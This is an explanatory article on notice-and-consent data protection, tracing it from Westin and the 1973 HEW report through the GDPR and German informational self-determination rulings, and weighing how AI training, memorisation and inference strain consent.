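# Notice and consent, informational self-determination and AI: where consent fails and what could replace it

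## How notice and consent works, and how AI systems use personal data

Notice and consent is a model of data protection in which an organisation describes how it will use personal data, and the person's agreement makes that use lawful. Personal data are any information relating to an identifiable individual, whom lawyers call the data subject. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is called the controller. Processing covers collecting, storing, analysing and almost anything else one can do with data. The model developed in the 1960s and 1970s around computerised records, when an organisation typically held a known set of facts for a known reason. An AI system can learn from such facts, reproduce them and derive new ones, and lawyers, regulators and researchers disagree about how well consent can still work.

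In an invented but ordinary case, a woman in Belgium has had swollen joints and a rash for months. She describes her symptoms to a chatbot, adds that her doctor suspects lupus, and asks whether she can go on working night shifts. The company behind the chatbot sends her an answer and stores the conversation. Months later, it uses that conversation, along with millions of others, to train its next model. It also runs the stored conversations through software that estimates things users never mentioned, such as their income, their mood, and whether they are about to change jobs.

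A customer opening an account with a company clicks a button under a privacy notice. Whether that click counts as consent to everything the company later does with her data depends on rules whose main principles are about fifty years old.

### Where the model came from

In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the American scholar Alan Westin defined privacy as people's claim to decide "when, how, and to what extent" others learn things about them. Austin (2019), in *Re-Reading Westin*, calls the book foundational to the field, and this definition is the part other scholars cite most often. It treats privacy as control over information, whereas older usage treated it as secrecy. The woman with the rash has not kept her illness secret, but on Westin's account she still has a privacy claim because she may want to decide who else learns of it. Westin (2003), in *Social and Political Dimensions of Privacy*,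 restated the definition and added that the claim also covers when others obtain the information and how they use it.

A committee advising the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (HEW) made the first official American attempt to turn this idea into rules. It heard more than 100 witnesses, and its 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed five principles of fair information practice. No record-keeping system should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record about them contains and how it is used. They should also be able to correct it. Organisations should make sure that data are reliable and take precautions against misuse. Finally, a person should be able to prevent information obtained for one purpose from being used for another "without his consent".

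Consent in that scheme controls the reuse of data more than its first use. The HEW committee was also less enthusiastic about individual control than later accounts tend to suggest. It quoted Westin's definition and objected that the definition gave the data subject a "unilateral" role, when most records arise from dealings between two parties who both have an interest in them. The committee wanted "mutuality", a right to take part in decisions about one's record without having sole control over them.

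Seven years later the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body made up mostly of rich democracies, issued international guidelines along similar lines. Under its *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Guidelines Governing the Protection of Privacy* (1980), organisations should collect data with the "knowledge or consent" of the data subject, but only "where appropriate". They should state their purposes no later than when they collect the data. They may then use it only for those purposes, or for others not incompatible with them, unless the data subject consents or the law authorises another use. The OECD's revised guidelines (2013) kept the wording on purposes and use.

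Consent entered European data protection law gradually. *The role of consent in an algorithmic society*, by Custers, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues, traces it through the early statutes. The world's first data protection law, in the German state of Hesse, contained a notion of approval. Sweden's 1973 act did not, and the French legislature left consent out of its 1978 act because it expected nobody to rely on it. The Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention used the word once, in a provision about assistance to people living abroad. Custers and colleagues nonetheless describe the OECD principles as placing informational self-determination at the centre. That reading is generous, because the principles qualify consent with the words "where appropriate". Informational self-determination is the right to decide in principle on the disclosure and use of one's own data, which Germany's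 Constitutional Court recognised in a 1983 judgment on the national census. By 1995, when the European Union adopted its Data Protection Directive, consent had become a separate ground for lawful processing. The directive did not explicitly state that silence is not consent or that people may withdraw consent, and British law accepted implied consent in some circumstances.

The United States has instead historically relied on statutes for particular sectors, such as the Fair Credit Reporting Act, and on self-regulation by companies through notice and choice, according to Reidenberg (2015). Notice and choice is the weaker American form of the model. A company publishes a privacy policy, and a customer who keeps using the service, or fails to opt out, counts as having agreed. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, listed the core principles it found common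 to privacy codes in several countries. Its *Fair Information Practice Principles* began with notice and choice, followed by access, security and enforcement. The codes of the 1970s and early 1980s had also contained substantive limits on data quality and use. Cate (2006), in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles*, argues that American and European legislators reduced these codes to narrow, legalistic procedures.

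### What counts as consent under the GDPR

The strictest widely applied version of the model is now the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016), which replaced the 1995 directive in May 2018. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of the data subject's wishes, expressed by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Each adjective is a separate legal condition, and the controller has to prove that it met all of them. *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (European Data Protection Board, 2020) explains how the EU's data protection authorities interpret these conditions.

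Consent is freely given only if the person can refuse without suffering for it. The Board's example is a photo-editing app that will not run unless users share their location and accept targeted advertising. Editing a photo requires neither, so the consent is invalid. Employers can rarely rely on consent, because staff will fear the consequences of saying no. A company may offer a version of a service with extra data use if it also offers a genuinely equivalent version without it. A competitor's product does not count as the alternative. If a company uses data for several purposes, people must be able to accept some and refuse others. If the chatbot company relies on consent and shuts out everyone who will not let it train on their conversations, there is a strong presumption that the consent was not freely given.

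Consent is specific only if it is given for a stated purpose. The Board describes this requirement as a safeguard against "function creep", the gradual widening of what an organisation does with data after people have handed them over. A cable television company that collected viewing habits to recommend films needs new consent before it lets advertisers target the same subscribers. The authorities give "improving users' experience" and "future research" as examples of purposes that are usually too vague.

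Informed consent requires, at a minimum, that the person knows who the controller is, what each processing operation is for, what type of data the controller will collect and use, and that she can withdraw consent. Where relevant, the controller must also inform her about automated decisions and the risks of sending data outside the EU. The controller must provide all of this in language an average person understands and may not hide it in the general terms and conditions.

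Unambiguous consent requires a deliberate act. Pre-ticked boxes, scrolling down a page and continuing to use a service do not count as consent. This is the sharpest difference from American notice and choice, which accepts continued use as agreement.

Article 7 of the GDPR also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. The Board gives the example of a music festival that collects consent to marketing with one click on its ticket page, and lets people withdraw by phoning a call centre on weekdays between eight and five. The call is free, but the arrangement is unlawful because phoning in office hours is more trouble than clicking. Anything the controller lawfully did before the withdrawal stays lawful. Afterwards, the controller must stop the processing that relied on consent, and must delete the data unless it has another lawful reason to keep them.

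The woman's message is also subject to a stricter rule because it concerns her health. Data about health is special-category data, as is data about ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, sexual orientation and a few other matters. Article 9 prohibits processing such data unless an exception applies, and the first exception it lists is explicit consent. "Explicit" means that the person makes an express statement, for example by signing or by ticking a "yes" box beside a sentence saying that she consents to the processing of her data. The Board also suggests a two-step procedure in which she replies "I agree" to an email and then confirms through a link. A general click on "continue" when she opened her account falls well short of explicit consent.

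### Consent is one legal basis out of six

European law allows some processing of personal data without consent. Article 6 of the GDPR lists six grounds, including consent, that make processing lawful. These are known as legal bases, and a controller needs only one.

A company may also process data without consent if it needs the data to perform a contract with the data subject. This is the natural basis for answering the woman's question, since nobody can answer a message without processing it. The Board interprets "necessary" strictly. The link between the data and the contract must be as direct and objective as a shop's need for a delivery address to send a parcel. Training a future model is harder to describe as necessary for answering her question.

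Three of the bases will rarely matter to a chatbot company. They cover processing the law requires, processing that protects someone's vital interests (such as in a medical emergency), and tasks carried out in the public interest or under official authority. The remaining basis, legitimate interest, matters a great deal. It allows necessary processing without consent unless the data subject's interests outweigh the controller's. Lawyers call this weighing the balancing test.

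Custers and colleagues point out that consent is the only one of the six legal bases that does not depend on necessity. The other five require the controller to show that it needs to process the data for the purpose in question. With consent, the person's agreement replaces that requirement. Giannopoulou (2020) argues in *Algorithmic systems* that this makes consent look ideal for software that uses large amounts of data, even though such software has difficulty meeting the conditions for consent.

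A controller has to choose its legal basis before it starts processing personal data and tell people which basis it has chosen. It cannot ask for consent and keep another basis as a backup. If the consent later turns out to be defective, the Board does not allow the controller to switch to legitimate interest, because people who believed they had a choice would find out that they did not.

To process special-category data, a controller needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and an exception under Article 9. Contract and legitimate interest are legal bases under Article 6 but not exceptions under Article 9. The exceptions include data that the person has manifestly made public, care by health professionals bound to secrecy, and scientific research with a basis in law. A private conversation with a commercial chatbot does not fit easily under any of these. Where no other exception applies,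 processing is lawful only with explicit consent.

### Purpose limitation and data minimisation

Controllers must also follow two principles, whichever legal basis they use. Under purpose limitation, they must collect data for stated purposes and may not later use the data in ways incompatible with those purposes. Under data minimisation, they may collect and keep only the data those purposes require.

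Purpose limitation allows some new uses of personal data. Article 5 of the GDPR treats further use for scientific or historical research, statistics and public-interest archives as compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. For other new uses that rest neither on consent nor on a specific law, Article 6 lists factors for the controller to consider. In the case of the woman's conversation, the company would roughly have to consider how closely training a model is linked to giving her an answer, the setting in which she wrote, and what she would expect of a company in that position. It would also consider how the new use could affect her and whether it has taken precautions, such as encryption or replacing her name with a code. The sensitivity of the data matters too, and hers are very sensitive because they concern her health. The regulation assigns no weights to these factors,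 so two careful lawyers could reach different conclusions.

Data minimisation limits the personal data a company may collect and keep to what its purpose requires. To answer the question, the company needs the text of the message. It probably doesn't need her contact list, and it would have to justify keeping the conversation for ten years. The rule still applies if she consents. In the Board's view, even valid consent cannot justify collecting data that the stated purpose does not require.

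### What an AI system does with the conversation

Developers first train a language model, the kind of software behind a chatbot. The model is a very large set of numbers, often many billions, that together determine which word is likely to follow a given stretch of text. Developers cut text into short pieces and have the software predict each piece from those before it. The software then measures how far off the prediction was and adjusts all the numbers slightly, so that the same text would produce a smaller error next time. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a model that can write fluently about lupus, tax law or cooking. The woman's conversation has shifted the numbers by a minute amount. Nobody can open the finished model and find an entry for her, and the company can run the model without keeping the conversation.

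The resulting model is also general-purpose. It may later be used to summarise contracts, tutor children or screen job applicants, and its developer may not have had any of these uses in mind when the woman was typing. Giannopoulou, writing before chatbots came into wide use, draws on the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale to argue that even the controller cannot foresee exactly what model, method or result will come out of the data. The controller can therefore hardly give the data subject these details in a notice.

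Memorising is a side effect of training. A model mostly retains patterns, such as that "lupus" tends to occur near "joints" and "rash". Sometimes it retains a passage almost word for word, and someone who types in the opening words can get the rest. This happens most readily with text that occurs many times in the training data, though a model can also memorise an unusual string of words that appears only a few times. A single chat among millions is therefore unlikely to be memorised, but if it contained the woman's name, town and diagnosis, a stranger could in principle get them from the model. Deleting the stored chat would not prevent this, because the numbers in the model would not change.

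Prediction produces information about a person that she never supplied and that may be wrong. Software uses data from people whose traits are known to learn which patterns of words or behaviour go with each trait, then looks for those patterns in everyone else. A general-purpose language model can often do something similar if an operator asks it to guess. Such a system might infer that the woman is a nurse, sleeps badly and is probably depressed from her mention of night shifts, a few professional turns of phrase and the hour at which she writes. These conclusions are called inferred data. She disclosed the lupus herself, but the depression is the software's estimate, and the company may act on it even if it is wrong.

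This concern predates AI. In 1973, HEW's committee already counted as personal data any record that gives "a clear basis for inferring personal characteristics", including a note that someone had attended a meeting. It also warned against "statistical stereotyping", in which an organisation treats a person as a bad risk because a statistical study places her in a certain group. The committee proposed letting people know about the label and contest it, but doubted that an individual acting alone would often succeed.

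Secondary use is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which the organisation collected them. A pharmacy does this without AI when it sells its customer list to an insurer. But AI gives organisations a reason to return to almost any old data, since data that have served their original purpose may still be useful for training. If the woman wrote to get an answer, training on her conversation and searching it for signs of depression are both secondary uses. The developer can also repurpose the finished model, for instance by licensing it to a recruitment firm.

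Each of these practices bears on a different part of the GDPR's definition of valid consent, or on the rules for withdrawing it.

| What the AI system does | Condition of consent under strain | Where the strain lies |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Specific | A general-purpose model has uses that nobody can list when the data come in |
| Memorising | As easy to withdraw as to give | Deleting the stored conversation leaves the trained model unchanged |
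| Predicting undisclosed traits | Informed, and explicit where the trait is special-category data | The person cannot weigh the disclosure of something she never wrote and may not know |
| Secondary use | Specific and unambiguous | Her click referred to the first purpose, and she has done nothing to signal agreement to the next |

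## What the right to informational self-determination protects

West Germany planned a full census for 1983, its first since 1970. The Census Act required people to state their name, address, date of birth, religion, education, occupation and main source of income. They also had to state how they travelled to work, how long the journey took, how they heated their homes and what rent they paid. Anyone who refused faced a fine, and filing an objection did not postpone the duty to answer. *The Right to Informational Self-Determination and the Value of Self-Development* (Rouvroy and Poullet, 2009) reports that the federal parliament had adopted the act unanimously.

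The right to informational self-determination originates in the *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Thirty people challenged the country's census act in six constitutional complaints before the authorities had sent out any forms. Normally they would have had to wait for a form and contest it in the administrative courts, but the court heard them early because the state meant to enforce the act against the whole population within a very short time. *A Human Right to Informational Self-determination*, a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, reports that two major human rights bodies in the Americas have since recognised the right.

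### Which provisions fell and which stood

The complainants in this famous case won only in part. The court upheld the survey and the duty to answer it, but struck down three provisions on what the authorities could do with the answers.

Section 9(1) of the act allowed municipalities to compare census answers with their population registers and correct the registers. Registration offices passed data on to other authorities, so people filling in the form could not foresee who would use their answers or for what purpose. The act forbade officials to use the answers against the person who gave them, but the court considered this insufficient. Section 9(2) allowed the statistical offices to send individual records to ministries and other bodies, and section 9(3) allowed them to send records to municipalities for planning. The offices had to remove names, but recipients under section 9(2) could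 still have easily worked out whom a record described. Neither provision made clear whether recipients could use the data only for statistics or also for ordinary administration. The court upheld section 9(4), which allowed transfers for scientific research without names and addresses, and observed that researchers are generally not interested in the individual.

The court also considered less intrusive ways of getting the same information. It accepted parliament's view that a voluntary sample would produce too many errors. It thought taking the data from existing official registers would be no less intrusive, because the state would first have to create a way to link records about the same person.

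It did require parliament to improve the survey. The authorities had to inform people of their rights in writing, keep names and addresses apart from the other answers and delete them as soon as possible. Census officials were not allowed to work in the immediate neighbourhood of their homes.

### The court's reasoning

The court relied on the general right of personality, which it derives from the constitution's guarantees of free personal development and human dignity. It rejected the complainants' arguments based on freedom of faith, freedom of expression and the inviolability of the home, because the constitution expressly permits questions about religious membership in statutory surveys, factual answers are not opinions, and an official can ask about heating without entering the home.

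The argument for the right began with computers, which let an authority store details about a person indefinitely, retrieve them within seconds from any distance, and combine them with data from other sources into a partial or almost complete profile. The person had no adequate way to check the profile or control its use.

The court continued that people who cannot tell what others know about them are less free to plan and decide. Someone who worries that the authorities record unusual behaviour, and may keep the record or pass it on, will try not to stand out. The court imagined a citizen who stays away from a lawful demonstration because they expect the authorities to register everyone there.

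The court held that this kind of caution harms the common good as well as the cautious person, because a free democracy depends on its citizens taking part. Rouvroy and Poullet quote the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who similarly argues that well-functioning societies promote dissent partly to protect dissenters, "but mostly to protect interests of their own".

The argument applies even if nobody misuses the data, as long as people cannot rule misuse out. It depends on a prediction about how people behave when they suspect they are being observed. The court defended this prediction as plausible but cited no measurements. The legal scholar Ralf Poscher traces the idea of such "chilling effects" to the US Supreme Court, which never based a data protection right on it (Poscher (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Right to Data Protection*).

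The German court concluded from this that the constitution protects people against unlimited collection, storage, use and sharing of their data. In principle, they may "decide themselves on the disclosure and use of their personal data".

### Three passages that qualify the right

That is the sentence people quote, but the judgment narrows it considerably, beginning with the words "in principle". The right does not give anyone "absolute or unlimited control over 'their' personal data", and the inverted commas around "their" are the court's own. The court reasons that information about a person also depicts social reality and cannot belong to that person alone. A record that a tenant pays a landlord 600 marks a month, for instance, describes both of them. People live in a community and must accept restrictions that serve an overriding public interest. Such restrictions need a clear statute,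 may go no further than necessary, and must come with organisational and procedural safeguards.

The court also held that, under automatic processing, one can no longer assume that any piece of data is insignificant, because its importance depends on how others may use it and what they can link it to. This reasoning still applies. For example, the hour at which the woman with the rash writes to her chatbot means little until software treats it as a sign of depression. The GDPR's list of special categories, by contrast, still sorts data largely by what they are about.

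The judgment generally requires parliament to define the purposes precisely when the state compels people to hand over data, and it forbids authorities to stockpile identifiable data for purposes yet to be decided. A census cannot comply, because planners will use its results for tasks that have not arisen yet. The court therefore exempted statistics from strict purpose limitation and required other protections instead. Officials must keep answers confidential while they can still be traced to a person, anonymise them as soon as possible, and guard against re-identification. Parliament must also consider whether a question could stigmatise people and whether anonymous collection would serve just as well. The court thought these safeguards would also help the statisticians, since people who distrust a census may not answer it truthfully.

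The developer of a general-purpose AI model has a problem similar to the census planner's, but the two cases are only partly comparable. The census was meant to produce facts about the population, and the state could use the statistics only for public functions. A chatbot company trains its model for commercial purposes, and the model can reveal facts about individuals. Anyone who relies on the statistics passage to defend open-ended training would also have to accept the confidentiality and anonymisation that the court required in exchange.

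### Control or safeguards

The court stressed that it was ruling only on data that the state demands from citizens. Nobody had asked the complainants for their consent or intended to. In the court's abridged English translation, the word "consent" appears only in a quotation from the statistics statute. The case nevertheless became a standard reference in debates about consent, and lawyers draw opposite conclusions from it.

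On one reading, the right gives individuals control over their data. In *Consent Under Pressure and the Right to Informational Self-Determination (1)*, a blog post for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, Staben (2012) argued that if each individual has authority over the disclosure and use of their data, it "seems inevitable" that processing requires their consent. He doubted that users of large online platforms were well informed or had much choice. Yet in *Consent Under Pressure and the Right to Informational Self-Determination (2)*, Staben (2012) concluded that some sort of consent had to remain the underlying principle, because the same disclosure can be intrusive in one place and welcome in another. For example, a user has good reason to tell a dating site her sexual orientation, but no good reason to tell her email provider. He feared that uniform statutory rules would either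 protect too little or block legitimate services. He accepted some mandatory limits. German law already barred employees from validly consenting to a genetic test by their employer, and the state has a duty to step in where one party can dictate the terms.

Poscher compares the structure of this reading to property law. An owner can object to any use of her land without permission, even if it does no damage. Likewise, any use of personal data without consent counts as an infringement that a statute must justify. Recording a number plate is one infringement, storing it is another, and combining it with location data is a third. The EU's Court of Justice reasons similarly. In 2020 it held that retaining people's phone traffic and location data interferes with their rights even if the data are not sensitive and nobody was inconvenienced.

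Poscher thinks this has become an empty formality. When he was vice-dean of his law faculty, he asked the university's alumni network for the addresses of the faculty's own graduates. The network refused because the graduates had not consented in writing. He concedes that the refusal was correct under the traditional approach.

On the rival reading, the right requires law and procedure to protect people from certain effects of data processing. Marion Albers, a German legal scholar, is one of its main proponents. In *Realizing the Complexity of Data Protection* (2014), Albers rejects the hope that a few simple principles could govern the field and calls for regulation on several levels. Poscher draws on her work to argue that collecting and processing data does no harm in itself, and that harm arises when someone derives information from the data and uses it in a particular setting. Albers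 also criticises the traditional approach for assuming that lawyers can foresee and steer almost everything an organisation will do. In *Conceptions of Data Protection and Privacy* (2026), she revisits these concepts in the context of digitalisation and AI, and treats data protection as an idea that grew partly out of privacy but is distinct from it.

Others hold related positions. Rouvroy and Poullet value informational self-determination because it contributes to personal development and democracy. Marsch, in *Das europäische Datenschutzgrundrecht*, challenges the use of the German model to interpret Article 8 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees the protection of personal data. He reads the article as requiring the legislature to enact adequate rules. HIIG, which published Staben's defence of consent, now tells general readers in *Why data protection doesn't protect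 data, but people* (2026) that the main responsibility does not rest with users alone.

Poscher goes furthest, denying that data protection is a separate fundamental right. In his view, it strengthens every other right by making that right effective earlier. A citizen normally cannot sue over the possibility that the police might one day break up her demonstration. But if the police start collecting data on demonstrators, she can object to the collection, even though the danger to her is still abstract.

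The judgment supports parts of both readings. The famous sentence supports the control reading, which also explains why the state had to justify the census at all, since asking people about their rent does them no obvious harm. The court also remarked that sharing identifiable census data against a person's will or without her knowledge would be impermissible, which leaves some room for consent. But it objected to the transfers because the provisions combined incompatible purposes and citizens could not tell from them what would happen to their answers. It did not propose consent as the remedy, and everything it ordered to protect the people filling in the forms was a matter of law and procedure.

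The safeguard reading therefore fits the outcome better, although Poscher overstates his version of it. He cites the demonstration example as evidence that the court was protecting other rights, such as freedom of assembly. But the court rejected the complaints based on faith, expression and the home, and found a violation of the right of personality. Poscher could reply that personality is one of the rights that data protection strengthens, but then the right of personality would protect most of what the separate right he denies would protect. He also writes that the court has stopped using the property-like formula in recent decisions, but the court repeated it in 2019.

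The most natural interpretation is that the person decides by default, and the state needs a good reason to override her decision. When it has one, safeguards have to protect her instead.

### Automated police analysis in 2023

Forty years after the census case, the Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) applied the right to software that searches police records. The state of Hesse had bought the Gotham system from Palantir in 2017 and ran it as hessenDATA. The system drew automatically on three police databases, and officers also used it to analyse phone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. About 2,100 people had access, and they used it in some 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of these, the aim was to prevent crimes as a precaution, which did not require a specific danger.

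One of the databases contained case files on suspects, witnesses, people who had reported crimes and people involved in road accidents. Hesse's interior ministry told the court that nobody in these files was "uninvolved" in the police sense, because anyone the police had documented was involved. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet used it.

The court held that the analysis interferes with the informational self-determination of everyone whose data it includes, even if the police collected the data lawfully. It then examined the interference in two stages.

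The first is purpose limitation. An authority may generally reuse data for the same task and to protect the same interests. If it wants to use data from intrusive surveillance for a new purpose, the court asks whether the constitution would allow it to collect the data again for that purpose by similarly intrusive means. Data from bugged homes and hacked computers are subject to even tighter limits.

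The second stage concerns the knowledge that the analysis creates. The court explained that purpose limitation dates from a time when people did most of the comparing and could compare only a limited amount of data. Software removes that limit and can produce suspicions and profiles that were not visible in any single file, so purpose limitation alone may no longer be enough. In 1983 the court had warned that linking could make trivial data important. It now treated the linking as a separate interference that needs its own justification.

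The strength of the justification required depends on the data and the method. Checking a name against a list is a minor interference, while an open-ended search for statistical patterns or a computer's assessment of how dangerous someone is would be much more serious. For serious interferences, the police need specific facts that point to a danger to life, limb, liberty or something of comparable weight. The laws in Hesse and Hamburg let them act earlier, with almost no limits on data or methods. The Federal Constitutional Court warned in its press release *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) that police could create comprehensive profiles "with just one click".

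The court declared Hamburg's provision void. It found Hesse's incompatible with the constitution but let the police keep using it under strict conditions until 30 September 2023 at the latest. The powers to analyse data to avert an existing danger stayed in force because the complaints against them were inadmissible.

Hesse's software did not use AI, but the wording of the law would have allowed it, and the court judged the law by what it permitted. *Artificial intelligence in court*, a commentary from the German digital research institute bidt, therefore describes the case as the first in which AI came before the country's highest court. The judges were concerned that self-learning systems can create their own profiles of suspects and gradually move away from what their programmers designed, until nobody can check the results. Police may use such systems only with special procedural safeguards.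 A parliament that wants to allow analysis before there is an identifiable danger must explicitly exclude self-learning systems. The court did not decide whether the existing safeguards were adequate for AI, because the complainants had not argued the point sufficiently. GFF, the civil liberties group behind the complaints, has also challenged data analysis powers in other German police laws.

Consent played no role here. A witness to a burglary cannot refuse to be included in the police's analysis and usually never learns of it, so only legal limits can protect him. The case also shows that such limits can have little effect in practice. Both states required the police by statute to label data so that restrictions on its use could take effect, but the statutes allowed exemptions, which the police used widely. At the hearing, everyone agreed that no labelling was actually taking place.

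### Private companies

Unlike the state, a chatbot company cannot fine people for refusing to answer, and it has rights of its own. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Right to be forgotten I* (2019) contains the court's fullest account of how these differences affect the right to informational self-determination. In that case, a man convicted of murder in 1982 wanted the magazine *Der Spiegel* to stop showing his full name in old articles in its online archive. The court decided the case under the part of the right of personality that protects people against public statements about them, so its remarks on informational self-determination are guidance and did not determine the result.

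In relation to the state, the citizen is free and the authorities must justify each step of processing her data. Between private parties, courts must weigh the freedoms of both sides. A company is free to gather and use information, and even to change what it uses the information for. The person concerned has no "general, let alone an unconditional" right to determine how others use her data, but she does have a right to substantial influence over what information others attribute to her.

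A company as dominant as the state may have obligations close or equal to the state's. The court observed that private firms, often with strong market positions, now provide services that people need for everyday life and that are hard to use without disclosing a lot of personal information. In such cases, the constitution may require strict purpose limits, "especially in combination with requirements to obtain consent". The court thus pairs consent with limits that apply regardless of what the person agreed to.

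The court also said that the main danger between private parties is that others use a person's data in opaque ways to assign her characteristics or profiles that she cannot control and that affect her development and equal participation in society. This description fits inferred data well.

None of this gives the woman in Belgium a claim under the German constitution. Even in Germany, the court applies German fundamental rights as its main standard only where EU law leaves member states some discretion. Where the GDPR leaves none, the EU Charter applies instead, so Marsch's dispute with the German model over Article 8 matters in practice.

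### What each reading implies for AI

On the control reading, the company should ask the woman before it trains a model on her conversation or estimates her mood from it. Poscher objects that AI makes this approach unworkable. Once a system has adjusted itself through millions of steps, even its programmers cannot tell which data it combined or how it weighted them, so nobody can justify each operation separately.

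His objection is weaker for training than for inference. The company may not know how the woman's words changed the model, but it can know whether it used her conversation as training data, and she can agree to that use or refuse it. With inference, neither of them can know in advance everything the software might conclude about her.

On the safeguard reading, the law should examine how a system affects people in use and which of their rights it endangers. This does not require tracing the model's internal calculations. In Poscher's example, facial recognition software makes mistakes, so the law should require the police to find other evidence before they arrest someone it has identified. The same approach leads towards usage-based rules, which govern particular uses of data whatever people agreed to at collection. It also leads towards the American scholar Daniel Solove's "murky consent",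 under which doubtful agreement gives a company only a weak and restricted licence.

Poscher also thinks the law should ignore small risks. Courts do not order a city to fell healthy trees just because a storm might bring one down, and he thinks people must likewise accept some everyday digital risks. An AI system that uses anonymised data with good protection against re-identification might pose a small enough risk to ignore.

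The difficulty is that the woman does not set the threshold. If a regulator decides that training on anonymised chats is safe enough, she has no say, even if she would rather keep her illness out of a commercial product. She also depends on legislators to write adequate rules and on organisations to follow them, and in Hesse neither happened. Under the control reading, she can refuse without waiting for either, provided she understands what the company is asking and can manage without its service if it turns her away.

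## The view that consent should carry less weight and legal duties more

Many privacy scholars think that people rarely understand what companies ask them to consent to, and that refusing often means losing a service they need. These critics would let consent justify less than it does now and would give companies duties that people cannot waive by consenting. Daniel Solove, a law professor at George Washington University, has made similar arguments for more than a decade. His *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) called the existing approach "privacy self-management" because it gives people notices and choices and leaves them to protect themselves.

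The critics have at least five arguments. These rest on different premises, so a reform that deals with one can leave the others standing.

### Five arguments against relying on consent

The argument from scale is that people don't have time to decide carefully about every use of their data. Thousands of organisations use data about an ordinary person, many of them in several ways, so people will make most of these decisions carelessly, however honest the notices are. Solove, in *Murky Consent* (2024), cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year.

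The GDPR requires a separate opt-in for each purpose, which adds to the number of decisions people must make. Asking less often, in broader terms, can make their consent less considered. The US Video Privacy Protection Act used to require consent each time a company disclosed that someone had watched a particular video. Netflix lobbied for a change, and Congress allowed a single consent to cover two years of viewing. A subscriber who would have hesitated before sharing one embarrassing film may not think of it when she agrees to share everything. Still, the argument from scale shows only that people cannot consent well to everything, and the law could require consent only for the few uses that matter most.

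Solove also argues from aggregation in his 2013 article. People decide about their data one disclosure at a time, and each disclosure may be harmless, but harm often arises later when someone combines them. A decision about a single disclosure therefore leaves out much of what the person would need to consider. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, give the well-known example of the American retailer Target, which used purchases such as vitamins, cotton balls and unscented products to predict which customers were pregnant. Unlimited time to read privacy notices would not have helped those customers, because no single purchase revealed a pregnancy.

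The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the transparency paradox in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). She argued that no privacy notice can be both complete enough to inform people and short enough for them to read. A notice that covers every recipient, condition and exception is too long and technical. A short notice omits details that often decide whether the practice is acceptable. Google's privacy policy took two minutes to read in 1999 and half an hour in 2018. At the other extreme, companies tell customers that they share data only with "trusted third parties".

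Even experts have this problem. In an excerpt from his book *On Privacy and Technology*, published by his training company TeachPrivacy, Solove writes that after 25 years of studying privacy he still doesn't know enough to make thoughtful choices about it. To assess one company properly, he would have to question its engineers and read its data-transfer agreements. The paradox has less force when one fact matters most. "We will train our models on your conversations" fits on one line, and the woman with the rash could act on it.

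Solon Barocas and Nissenbaum argued in *Big Data's End Run around Procedural Privacy Protections* (2014) that unforeseeable uses of data also undermine consent. Valid consent requires a description of what the person is agreeing to. But analysts of large datasets often search for patterns without knowing what they will find, and think of uses afterwards. A company cannot describe those predictions and uses when it asks for consent. It must either state its purpose so loosely that agreement means little, or keep to the purposes it already has and give up the discoveries. Barocas and Nissenbaum concluded that consent should never have had to carry "the entire burden of protecting privacy".

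This is the hardest of the five arguments to answer within the consent model, because clearer wording, more time and fairer terms would not address it. The obvious remedy, asking people again when a new use appears, brings back the problem of scale.

The argument from power concerns the person's freedom to refuse. Bietti (2020), in *Consent as a Free Pass*, argues that consent can make an intrusion legitimate only under fair background conditions. The person must be giving up something she is able to give up, her consent must not significantly harm others, and objectionable differences in power must not shape the setting in which she decides. Large online platforms set their terms alone, and people who reject those terms lose access to services they depend on. On Bietti's account, users' agreement does not legitimise what the platforms do. She is criticising notice and consent as a default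 practice, so a platform could not answer her by showing that one user had thought carefully before clicking.

Bietti also thinks the practice does harm by making users responsible for outcomes that nobody could reasonably have chosen and by building resistance to alternatives. Hugging Face's *I Clicked "I Agree", But What Am I Really Consenting To?* (2025) illustrates the imbalance with a 2019 decision by Germany's competition authority, which found that Facebook had abused its dominant position by making users agree to extensive data collection across several platforms.

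The GDPR's requirement that consent be "freely given" partly meets this objection, since a chatbot company that lets users refuse training on their data and still use the service has removed the most obvious pressure to consent. Bietti would probably not be satisfied, because she holds that some protections, including those against manipulation and discrimination, have a core that people cannot sign away on any terms.

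### What AI makes worse

All five arguments apply to data processing without AI. Scale and power are problems wherever many organisations collect data or a few of them dominate a market. The transparency paradox also arises without AI, but AI aggravates it because developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. AI most strengthens the arguments from aggregation and unforeseeability, because software can easily combine scattered details and a general-purpose model has open-ended uses. Solove adds that a person who knew how an algorithm works still could not predict what it would infer about her unless she also knew the other data it draws on, including data about many other people.

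Pistilli and Trevelin, who work at the AI company Hugging Face, identify three problems that together create what they call a "consent gap". The scope problem is that people can agree to the use of their data in training but cannot foresee everything the model might later produce. In their example, a voice actor records speech for audiobooks, and a model trained on the recordings could make the actor's voice endorse a politician or give financial advice. Often people have not agreed to any use of their data, as when Clearview AI collected billions of photographs from the internet to build a facial recognition tool.

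The temporality problem is that people consent once, while the model continues to exist and change. Withdrawing consent is difficult once training is complete, and further training moves the model away from what people agreed to. A company that builds on someone else's model often lacks the original data, so it could not find those people to ask them again.

Pistilli and Trevelin call their third problem the autonomy trap, in which people exercise their autonomy by consenting and can end up with less of it. For example, borrowers who let a lender use their financial histories may help to build a system that later restricts their access to credit or housing.

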